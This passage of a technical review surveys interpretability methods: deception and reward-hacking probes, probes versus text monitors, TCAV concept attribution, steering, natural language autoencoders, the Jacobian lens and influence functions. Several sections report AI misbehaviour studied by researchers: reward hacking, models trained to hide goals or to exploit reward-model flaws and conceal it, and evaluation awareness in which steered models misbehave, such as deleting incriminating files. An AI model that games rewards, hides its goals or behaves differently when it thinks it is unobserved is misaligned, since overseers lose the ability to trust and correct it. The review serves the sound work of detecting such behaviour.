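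This supports the view that the direction represents gaming a measure. It is weaker evidence about how well the probes detect it, which depends on recall and false alarms in new runs. Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a stake in the result. That makes an outside replication especially valuable, and the correction to the deception probe shows how much a replication can change a result.

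Reward hacking also differs from misuse in its base rate. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three benchmarks and three large open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max). Its count included behaviour such as reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions. If half of all runs are positive, 99% of the flags from a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate are correct. With one positive run in 10,000, fewer than 1% are. Precision measured on these benchmarks would therefore be a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

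### Remedies for distribution shift

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that probes on prompts work equally well when the deployed model runs with a different batch size or numerical precision than in the laboratory. Changes in content matter far more. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same deception dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of ten datasets. Probes trained with the original honest and deceptive prompts averaged 0.689 on those ten. The activations contained the information, but the probes trained with the original prompts had learned directions that didn't transfer.

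The most direct remedy is broader training data. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, labelled by whether the model says something that contradicts what it has been shown. They trained probes on them and tested the probes on agents that had been told to carry out a hidden task alongside their assigned one. AUROC rose with the amount of training data and was still rising at the full training set. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) also found that larger training sets improved transfer for probes that detect when an agent has read a hidden malicious instruction.

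More training data doesn't always improve a probe. Cunningham and colleagues saw no further improvement after about the first quarter of their training examples. When Cooney and colleagues trained the deception probe on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Their probe read a single layer, which may have limited what it could learn from the variety. On Kimi K3, the largest model Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, while designs that combine many layers and tokens reached 0.98.

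Natarajan and colleagues instead tried matching the probe to the kind of deception. They wrote 57 pairs of honest and deceptive prompts, some for specific types such as concealment or bluffing, and trained a probe with each. The best single probe was only slightly better than the original. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset gave a much larger gain, but they made that choice using the test results, so that gain is an upper limit.

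Two other methods restrict the probe to a few directions that seem likely to transfer to new settings. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. They had a language model compare examples from both ends of each direction and rate whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. The probe used only the 19 directions with the top rating. The method needs no data from the new setting, but they tested it on only one 8-billion-parameter model with one training dataset.

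Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, derived the directions from personas. They had a model answer questions as eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist, and averaged its activations for each persona. Probes trained on the three main directions of variation among these averages did better than ordinary probes on most pairs of different training and test datasets. The largest gains came where ordinary probes had transferred badly, but some probes got worse on the dataset they were trained on. The models were again small, with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

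Another method represents each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports gains from this method on mathematics and trivia, but none between two datasets of harmful content.

| Remedy | Study | Test | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single prompt pair | Natarajan and colleagues | Average of ten deception datasets | 0.689 | 0.721 |
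| Best prompt pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | Natarajan and colleagues | The same ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |
| Directions selected by a language model | Yoo and Skapars | Role-play to insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 |
| Directions selected by a language model | Yoo and Skapars | Role-play to sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Similarity to anchor examples | *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* | One set of mathematics problems to another | 0.630 | 0.753 |
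| Similarity to anchor examples | *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* | Between two harmful-content datasets | 0.783 | 0.779 |

The rows come from different tests, so the gains aren't directly comparable. Broader data is the best-supported option for large models and long agent runs. Selecting directions is worth trying when labelled data comes from only one source, but an AUROC of 0.662 is far too low for a monitor.

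### Probes and monitors that read text

On the hidden-task tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes with text monitors, which are language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitor. The difference was clearer at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. They set every detector's threshold on the test data, so the comparison is fair, but recall may be lower in deployment. They also say that false positives are likely to be a problem in real use.

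Their probes need somewhat more compute than the simplest kind. After each step, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The model has to process these extra tokens, but this still takes far less compute than having another large model read the transcript.

Probes have a clear advantage when the text doesn't contain the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues took eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and tested whether a probe could distinguish these false denials from true denials of goals the models didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models. A simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". This had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, against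 0.908 for the probe, so a developer should try it first.

Text monitors do better than probes when the evidence is written down. On the 13 models trained to lie, a judge that read the models' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the best probe. This comparison is biased towards the judge, because Cooney and colleagues kept only lies that the reasoning revealed. Text monitors also need no access to activations, and a developer can change what they look for by rewriting a prompt. They are the better choice for an outside auditor, or for a small number of important cases where reading each one is practical.

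A probe is the better first stage for screening all traffic, and it can still contribute in the second. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers, and that combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to measure this contribution by comparing a text monitor's performance with and without the probe's scores. A team that already runs a text monitor should make that comparison at the false-positive rate it uses in production.

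## Measuring whether a human concept affected the output

A monitor can work well even if the property it detects has no effect on the model's answers. But a doctor who suspects that a skin-cancer classifier responds to rulers in the photographs needs to know how much the rulers affect its output. Concept attribution estimates this effect by fitting a direction for the concept and measuring how the output changes along that direction. Many errors come from the fitting, because the direction may also represent things other than the concept it is labelled with.

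### TCAV step by step

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It has five steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. Thirty examples of a concept were sometimes enough.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations at one layer and train a linear probe to separate them. The CAV, v, is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1.
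3. For each image x of the class under study, such as zebras, compute how fast the class logit rises as the activation moves along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(a)·v, where a is the layer's activation for x and h is the rest of the network, which turns a into the logit.
4. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images with a positive derivative: TCAV = (number of images with S(x) > 0) / (number of images).
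5. Repeat with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5 on average.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradients for four zebra photographs are (2, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The derivatives are 2.0, 0.6, 0.8 and −0.2, so the TCAV score is 3/4. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores higher than one with a large positive effect on most of them.

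The fifth step is necessary because any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. When Kim and colleagues tested textures on the zebra class in two well-known image classifiers, "dotted" scored high at one layer but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important for zebras.

That result is the expected one, so it is weak evidence that the method works. In a better test, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, varying the share of wrong captions between networks. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see which had relied on them. For cabs, all four networks still did well, and the image concept had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the image concept's score rose as the share of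 wrong captions increased.

TCAV can also help explain a model's mistakes. A network that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild class, TCAV gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease, which is consistent with the error.

### How an ignored concept can appear influential

The toy network's output is y = 2 × h1, so the gradient at the hidden layer is (2, 0) for every input. Only h2 depends on x3, so the correct direction for the concept "x3 is on" is (0, 1), and the derivative along it is 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

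Now suppose that h1 is on in all the concept examples but in only a quarter of the others. The averages of the two sets differ by 0.75 in h1 and by 1 in h2. Scaling the direction (0.75, 1) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), and the derivative along this direction is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The derivative is positive for every input, so the TCAV score is 1, even though the network's output does not depend on x3.

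The significance test can't detect this error. It repeats the analysis with new random images but keeps the same concept examples, so h1 accompanies the concept in every run. Choosing counterexamples in which h1 is on as often as in the concept examples fixes the problem.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced the same error in a trained network. They generated images of coloured and textured shapes and studied the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. When colour and shape were independent in the data, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" also scored high. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably didn't rely on red.

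A simple check is to compute the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts. The similarity between "red" and "triangle" rose as the two concepts occurred together more often. It was often negative for concepts that exclude each other, so a CAV for "red" partly means "not blue and not green".

The choice of counterexamples also changes what a CAV represents. For a melanoma classifier, Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs for the features that dermatologists look for. These CAVs were only 50–65% accurate with random images as counterexamples, and 60–75% accurate with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. CAVs for irrelevant features such as rulers and dark corners reached 80–90%. Analysts should report CAV accuracy, because a TCAV score means little if the CAV barely separates images with the concept from images without it.

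### Different layers, different answers

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and its results can differ between layers. In one of the generated datasets, "cross" appeared to make the class "solid red squares" more likely at one layer and less likely at the next, although the CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer. In a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" influenced the classes "tiger" and "leopard" only in the second-to-last layer tested.

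Nicolson and colleagues measure agreement across layers as |2 × (share of layers scoring above random CAVs − 0.5)|. If three of four layers score above random CAVs, agreement is |2 × (0.75 − 0.5)| = 0.5. Agreement was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the cases in the generated data and 14% of those in the photographs. They recommend fitting CAVs at several layers and checking whether a CAV depends on the concept's position in the image, because examples with stripes on the left produce a CAV for "stripes on the left".

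### Two ways to fit the direction

The direction that best separates two sets of examples can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with a model whose logit is a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activation's coordinates. The concept adds (1, 1) to the activation, so it changes the logit by 1 − 1 = 0.

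Suppose unrelated features of the images add noise with a variance of 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. A classifier gives the noisier coordinate less weight, as linear discriminant analysis did in the earlier probe example, so its direction is proportional to (0.25, 1). The derivative along this direction is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the concept wrongly appears to lower the logit. The derivative along the difference of means, (1, 1), is 0, which is correct.

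Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for CAVs. They tested it on skin-lesion images after adding timestamps to some of the melanoma photographs so that a network would learn to rely on the timestamps. They then retrained the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp direction. Before the correction, LRP attributed 62% of the relevance to the timestamp. This fell to 55% with a CAV from a support vector machine, the usual classifier, and to 26% with the difference of means. Accuracy on clean images fell by one or two points.

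The difference of means doesn't solve the problem of correlated concepts, which Pahde and colleagues leave to future work. It also produced the misleading direction (0.6, 0.8) in the toy network. If the only activations in that network are (1, 1) for the concept and (0, 0) and (1, 0) for the other examples, a support vector machine finds the correct direction, (0, 1). The analyst should compute both directions. If their TCAV scores differ, the cause could be noise or a correlated concept, and balanced examples help to tell which.

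### Scores near zero

In the toy network, a small fitting error might produce the direction (0.01, 1) in one run and (−0.01, 1) in another. The derivatives are 0.02 and −0.02, so the TCAV score is 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. With a hundred times as many examples, the errors might shrink to ±0.001, but the score would still jump between 0 and 1. A derivative of exactly zero also gives a score of 0, which looks like a strong negative influence.

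In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace the count of positive derivatives with the average of Φ(α × S(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the score reacts to the sign. With α = 10, derivatives of 0.02 and −0.02 give 0.58 and 0.42, while a derivative of 1.2 gives almost exactly 1. They derive suitable values of α assuming the errors are normally distributed.

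Analysts usually average over several runs to reduce the variance. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that this variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs. But if the number of examples is fixed, more runs leave fewer examples for each CAV, so Schnoor and colleagues recommend fitting a single CAV to all the examples. An analyst who keeps the standard score should at least report the average derivative next to it.

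### Discovering concepts without labels

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds candidate concepts automatically. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network, groups segments with similar activations and ranks the groups by TCAV score. A person then looks at each group and names it. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, uses 50 images per class by default. It cuts each image into 15, 50 and 80 segments, for a total of up to 7,250, and sorts the segments into 10 groups.

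ACE cuts images into segments without using the network, so a segment may not match anything the network represents as a unit. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) points out that ACE also has to enlarge and pad each segment to the size of a full image. The padding may affect the network's activations. CRAFT, a 2023 method by Thomas Fel and colleagues, instead finds a small set of directions and writes each activation as a sum of non-negative multiples of them. With the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 2, 3) is 3 times the first plus 2 times the second.

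A list of discovered concepts may leave out most of what the network uses. Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score in 2020 to measure this. The analyst reduces each activation to its concept scores, trains a small network to rebuild the activation from them, and lets the original network finish the computation:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

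If the original network is 90% accurate, the rebuilt version is 74% accurate and guessing gives 10%, completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8. This measure is unrelated to the completeness property of Integrated Gradients. Concepts can score highly without being meaningful. In a layer with 512 dimensions, 512 random directions would almost certainly score 1, because together they determine the activation exactly. The fair comparison is between the concepts' score and the score of an equal number of random directions.

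### Building the concepts into the network

The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and the last part receives only those predictions. A bird classifier might predict "striped wing" and "hooked beak" and use those predictions to choose a species. To measure a concept's effect, a user changes its predicted value and runs the last part again.

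The design needs concept labels for the training data, and it can reduce accuracy. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who introduced these models in 2020, found that an ordinary network misclassified about 17.5% of bird photographs, compared with about 20% for a bottleneck model with both parts trained together and 24% for one with the parts trained separately. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

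Another problem is leakage, where the concept predictions carry information beyond the concepts. Suppose two species both have striped wings. The first part of the model could output 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other, and the last part could use that difference to tell them apart. The explanation "striped wing" would then be misleading. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 before the last part removes this difference, so a large drop in accuracy after rounding suggests leakage. The concept predictions can also be right for the wrong reason. Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Raman and colleagues in which some bottleneck models predicted concepts from parts of the image far from the object.

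### Concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess only by playing against itself, so researchers could look for concepts in it that people don't already have. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) used probes to show that many human chess concepts became decodable from its network during training. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for new concepts by searching for directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero selected from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and if training on positions that illustrated it improved a weaker version of the network.

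In a test of whether people could learn these concepts, four chess grandmasters first solved some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final set. Four players are too few to separate learning a concept from ordinary practice, but the test has the advantage of not requiring anyone to name the concept correctly.

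### From concept directions to steering language models

For language models, researchers usually replace the two sets of images with two sets of prompts. In representation engineering, for example, Zou and colleagues prompted a model to behave honestly or dishonestly and took the main direction of variation in the differences between its activations. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the process for character traits such as sycophancy. A language model writes opposing instructions from a description of the trait, and the researcher subtracts the average activation over responses without the trait from the average over responses with it. Chen and colleagues called the result a persona vector and used such vectors to monitor and change a model's character.

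Steering along these directions tests a concept's effect more directly than TCAV's derivative does. It changes the activation from h to h′ = h + αv, where v is the concept direction and a negative α inhibits the concept. TCAV's derivative estimates the effect of a very small step, whereas steering takes a step large enough to be useful and lets us observe how the model's output changes.

However, steering doesn't check whether the label is correct. In the toy network, moving one unit along the misleading direction (0.6, 0.8) raises y by 1.2, as TCAV predicted, but the increase comes from h1, not x3. A comparison with random directions can't show that a label is wrong either.

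### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using steering as a causal test. Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in safety tests, but it often remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic wanted to know whether this evaluation awareness explained the good behaviour. The main test used 100 scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting incriminating files. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none.

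The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder. The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one describing an AI "undergoing testing" and another describing it "having a conversation with a user". They inhibited one direction at a time.

Every direction reduced the remarks about testing. Misbehaviour rose to 8–9% for the most effective directions, but most directions gave 1–5% or none. Ten random sparse-autoencoder directions of the same length produced no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering. The effect was weaker in two other tests:

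| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Misbehaviour after inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical opportunities | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 directions in one set of scenarios, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make effects visible, so it is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves outside tests. The lowest non-zero results are also weak evidence, because 0 cases out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

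Two other explanations remain possible. Steering may have weakened the model's reasoning, or a direction may combine evaluation awareness with something about ethics, as (0.6, 0.8) combined h1 with h2. Anthropic considers the second explanation unlikely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. For the main test, Anthropic seems justified in concluding that the good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness.

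In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested, but that this evaluation awareness had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

### Natural language autoencoders

Every method so far needs a list of concepts or a person to name the ones it finds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained language models to describe activations in ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from z alone. Training minimises the average squared error, ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖².

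They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the reconstructor's error is 0.15 and guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Their NLAs explained a fraction of 0.6–0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. So that the verbaliser would start with readable text, the researchers first trained it on passages paired with another model's guesses about what a language model would be processing at that point. This brought the fraction to 0.3–0.4 before the main training.

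NLAs have been most useful for suggesting hypotheses during audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for training examples with a translated question and an untranslated answer, and they found some.

In a more controlled test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models (the automated graders used in training) and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, since explanations from NLAs at a later layer didn't mention reward models. When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained documents about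 the flaws, simple search worked well and the NLA didn't improve the results.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The share of responses counted as aware was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those, the model's text never mentioned a test. In real coding sessions, the rate was 4% (2 of 50). The rate generally rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. Because it depends on the choice of 50 tokens, it can be used to compare conditions but doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

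### When the descriptions are false

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

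*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a more serious reason for caution. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, it replaced the initial guesses with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. This is possible because the verbaliser and reconstructor can share a code. For example, if the verbaliser always writes "cat" for activations about dogs, the reconstructor can learn to turn "cat" back into a dog activation.

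Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, which made reconstruction only slightly worse. But paraphrasing and translation preserve meaning, so this check can detect codes in the wording but not false statements that the NLA uses consistently.

A stronger test is to edit a description and steer the model with the result. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". A claim from an NLA should therefore be treated as a hypothesis until steering, the training data or another method supports it.

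The method also takes a lot of compute. Training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the initial stage. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so applying the method to every token of a long transcript is impractical.

### The Jacobian lens

A method that takes less compute describes an activation with single words from the model's vocabulary. A language model multiplies its final-layer activation by a matrix W to get a logit for each token. The logit lens applies W directly to an earlier layer's activation, but earlier layers may represent the same information in different coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) corrects for this with the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens uses a matrix J that measures how a small change in that layer's activation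 changes the final-layer activation at the same token and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. For an activation h, it ranks tokens by their scores in W × J × h, after a normalisation step.

Suppose W takes the logit for "spider" from the first coordinate and the logit for "ant" from the second, and the later layers swap the two coordinates on average. For the activation (1, 3), the logit lens gives "spider" a logit of 1 and "ant" a logit of 3. Multiplying by J first turns the activation into (3, 1), so the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first. Each token's direction is in effect an average gradient of its logit, so the Jacobian lens needs no concept examples. It describes which tokens an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, whereas TCAV measures an effect on the class under study.

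The lens can show intermediate steps that never appear in the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at later ones. To test whether the concepts the lens shows affect the answer, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then replaced that item's direction with another's before the model answered. In 88% of trials, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

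They also split each concept's activation vector into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The expressible part contained only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens therefore captures most of what determines the model's reports about a concept.

For this reason, a word's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model isn't using the concept. In one example, the model correctly produced an adjective as the next word of a passage, but "adjective" never appeared among the top words in the lens. When the researchers asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" did appear while the model processed the same passage. The basic version of the lens also misses concepts that take more than one token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

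The lens adds little overhead to generating text if it tracks only a small set of words, according to *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis*. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models, so an analyst often doesn't need to compute J. Neuronpedia warns that swaps can easily be too strong in smaller models, and *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on one from 2019.

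Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) traced some of the lens's errors to token positions with very noisy gradients, which distort the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original lens without other changes. In their tests, it recovered intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original.

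## Explaining an output by training examples, prototypes and counterfactuals

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. The applicant might ask which past loans in the training data led to the rejection, which past applicants the model treats as similar, or what would have to change for the model to accept. All three answers are called "example-based explanations", but they come from different methods, and an answer to one question is poor evidence about the others. For example, a past loan can closely resemble the application and still have had little effect on the decision.

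### The influence function

Retraining the model without each training example in turn usually takes too much compute, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the influence function from statistics. Their method needs only one trained model.

Training looks for weights that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over the n examples. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give the loss of one training example z a small extra weight ε. Its gradient, g_z, pushes the model's weights away from the old minimum until the rest of the loss pushes back equally hard. The strength of that resistance depends on the curvature of the average loss, which is described by its table of second derivatives, the Hessian H. If the weights move by Δ, the two forces balance when HΔ + εg_z = 0, so

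Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g_z

Removing z changes its weight by −1/n. Multiplying the resulting movement by the gradient of the loss on a test case, g_test, gives the influence estimate:

change in test loss if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_z

A positive value means the example helped, because removing it would raise the loss. Koh and Liang's score has the opposite sign, so a study should state its convention. It should also state whether the loss is computed against the correct label or the model's prediction. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's prediction as the label, so a positive score there means removing the example would lower the model's confidence in that prediction, whether or not it is right.

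The inverse Hessian takes the most computation. H has one row and one column per weight, so a model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. For n training examples and p weights, computing and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. Koh and Liang avoid forming H explicitly. They approximate H⁻¹g_test through repeated products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient, and reuse the result for every training example.

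In one test, researchers removed most of the children from a set of hospital records, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. A model trained on the remaining records misclassified many children. For one such error, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential training examples. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

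### An estimate worked by hand

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and predicts θ for every case. The loss on a value x is half the squared error, ½(x − θ)², so training on the values 1, 2 and 6 gives their mean, θ = 3. For a test value of 2, the loss is ½(2 − 3)² = 0.5.

If we remove the 6 and retrain, the prediction becomes 1.5 and the test loss becomes ½(2 − 1.5)² = 0.125. The true change in test loss is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375.

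For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss at a value x is θ − x. This gives g_test = 3 − 2 = 1 and g_z = 3 − 6 = −3. The second derivative is 1, so H = 1, and the estimate is (1/3) × 1 × 1 × (−3) = −1.0. The same two calculations for the other training values give:

| Value removed | New prediction | True change in test loss | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1.5 | +0.67 |
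| 2 | 3.5 | +0.625 | +0.33 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −0.375 | −1.0 |

The estimates have the right signs and rank the examples correctly from most helpful to most harmful, but their sizes are badly wrong. The 6 has the largest estimate in absolute value, though it actually matters least, and the estimate of −1.0 would take the test loss from 0.5 to −0.5, which is impossible.

The error has two sources. The formula moves the prediction by 3/n = 1, but removing one of n values moves the mean by 3/(n − 1) = 1.5. The formula also treats the test loss as a straight line, although the loss flattens as the prediction approaches 2 and rises again after passing it. Both errors shrink with more data, because each example then moves the prediction less. If the training set contains 100 copies of each value, removing one 6 moves the mean by 3/299 and changes the test loss by −0.00998. The estimate is −3/300 = −0.01,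 an error of 0.2%.

### Cheaper approximations for large models

TracIn, a 2020 method, does not use the Hessian. It uses checkpoints saved during training. At each one, it takes the dot product of the test gradient and the training example's gradient and multiplies it by the learning rate (the size of the training steps). It then adds up the results. A positive total means that training steps on the example tended to reduce the test loss.

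TracIn scores can disagree with the effect of removing an example. Suppose training of the one-weight model starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and we save checkpoints at θ = 0 and θ = 3. At the first checkpoint, the gradients for the test value of 2 and the training value of 6 are −2 and −6, so the contribution is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. At the second, the gradients are 1 and −3, so the contribution is −0.3. The total is +0.9, and the positive score means that the 6 is classed as helpful. The 6 pulled the prediction towards 2 early in training, but the final model would be better without it.

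Datamodels instead require retraining the model many times on random subsets of the data. The researcher records each model's output on the test case and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which examples were included. Each example's coefficient is its influence. TRAK avoids most of the retraining by treating the trained model as approximately linear in its weights, compressing the gradients with random projections and averaging over a few models. According to Barez and colleagues, it matches the quality of datamodels with much less compute.

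In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters using EK-FAC, a corrected version of an earlier method called K-FAC. EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers and approximates each layer's block of the Hessian by combining two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the block has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while the two small matrices together have about 34 million. In the larger models, the influential passages were often related to the query by theme rather than wording, but influence fell to nearly zero when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) credits a newer method, LoRIF, with extending gradient-based attribution to models with 70 billion parameters.

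### Scoring the estimates against retraining

The usual measure for comparing these methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers:

1. remove a random fraction of the training data, such as 1%, retrain the model and record its output on a test case
2. predict that output by adding up the estimated effects of the removed examples
3. repeat this for many random subsets, and take the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

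A score of 1 means that the predictions are in exactly the right order, though their values may still be inaccurate. The three estimates in the table above have a rank correlation of 1 with the true values.

Until recently, scores on neural networks were low. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) raised them in *MAGIC* by fixing every source of randomness in training, including the starting parameters and the order of the data, and differentiating through the whole training run. This gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to each training example's weight, without assuming that training reached a minimum.

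| Method | Model | Study | LDS, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | Classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.25 |
| MAGIC | The same | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.96 |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B language model, fine-tuning only | Ilyas and Engstrom | 0.97 |
| MAGIC | CIFAR-10 classifier | Chen and colleagues | 0.91 |
| SPELL | The same | Chen and colleagues | 0.34–0.45 |
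| MAGIC | Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuning only | Chen and colleagues | 0.995 |
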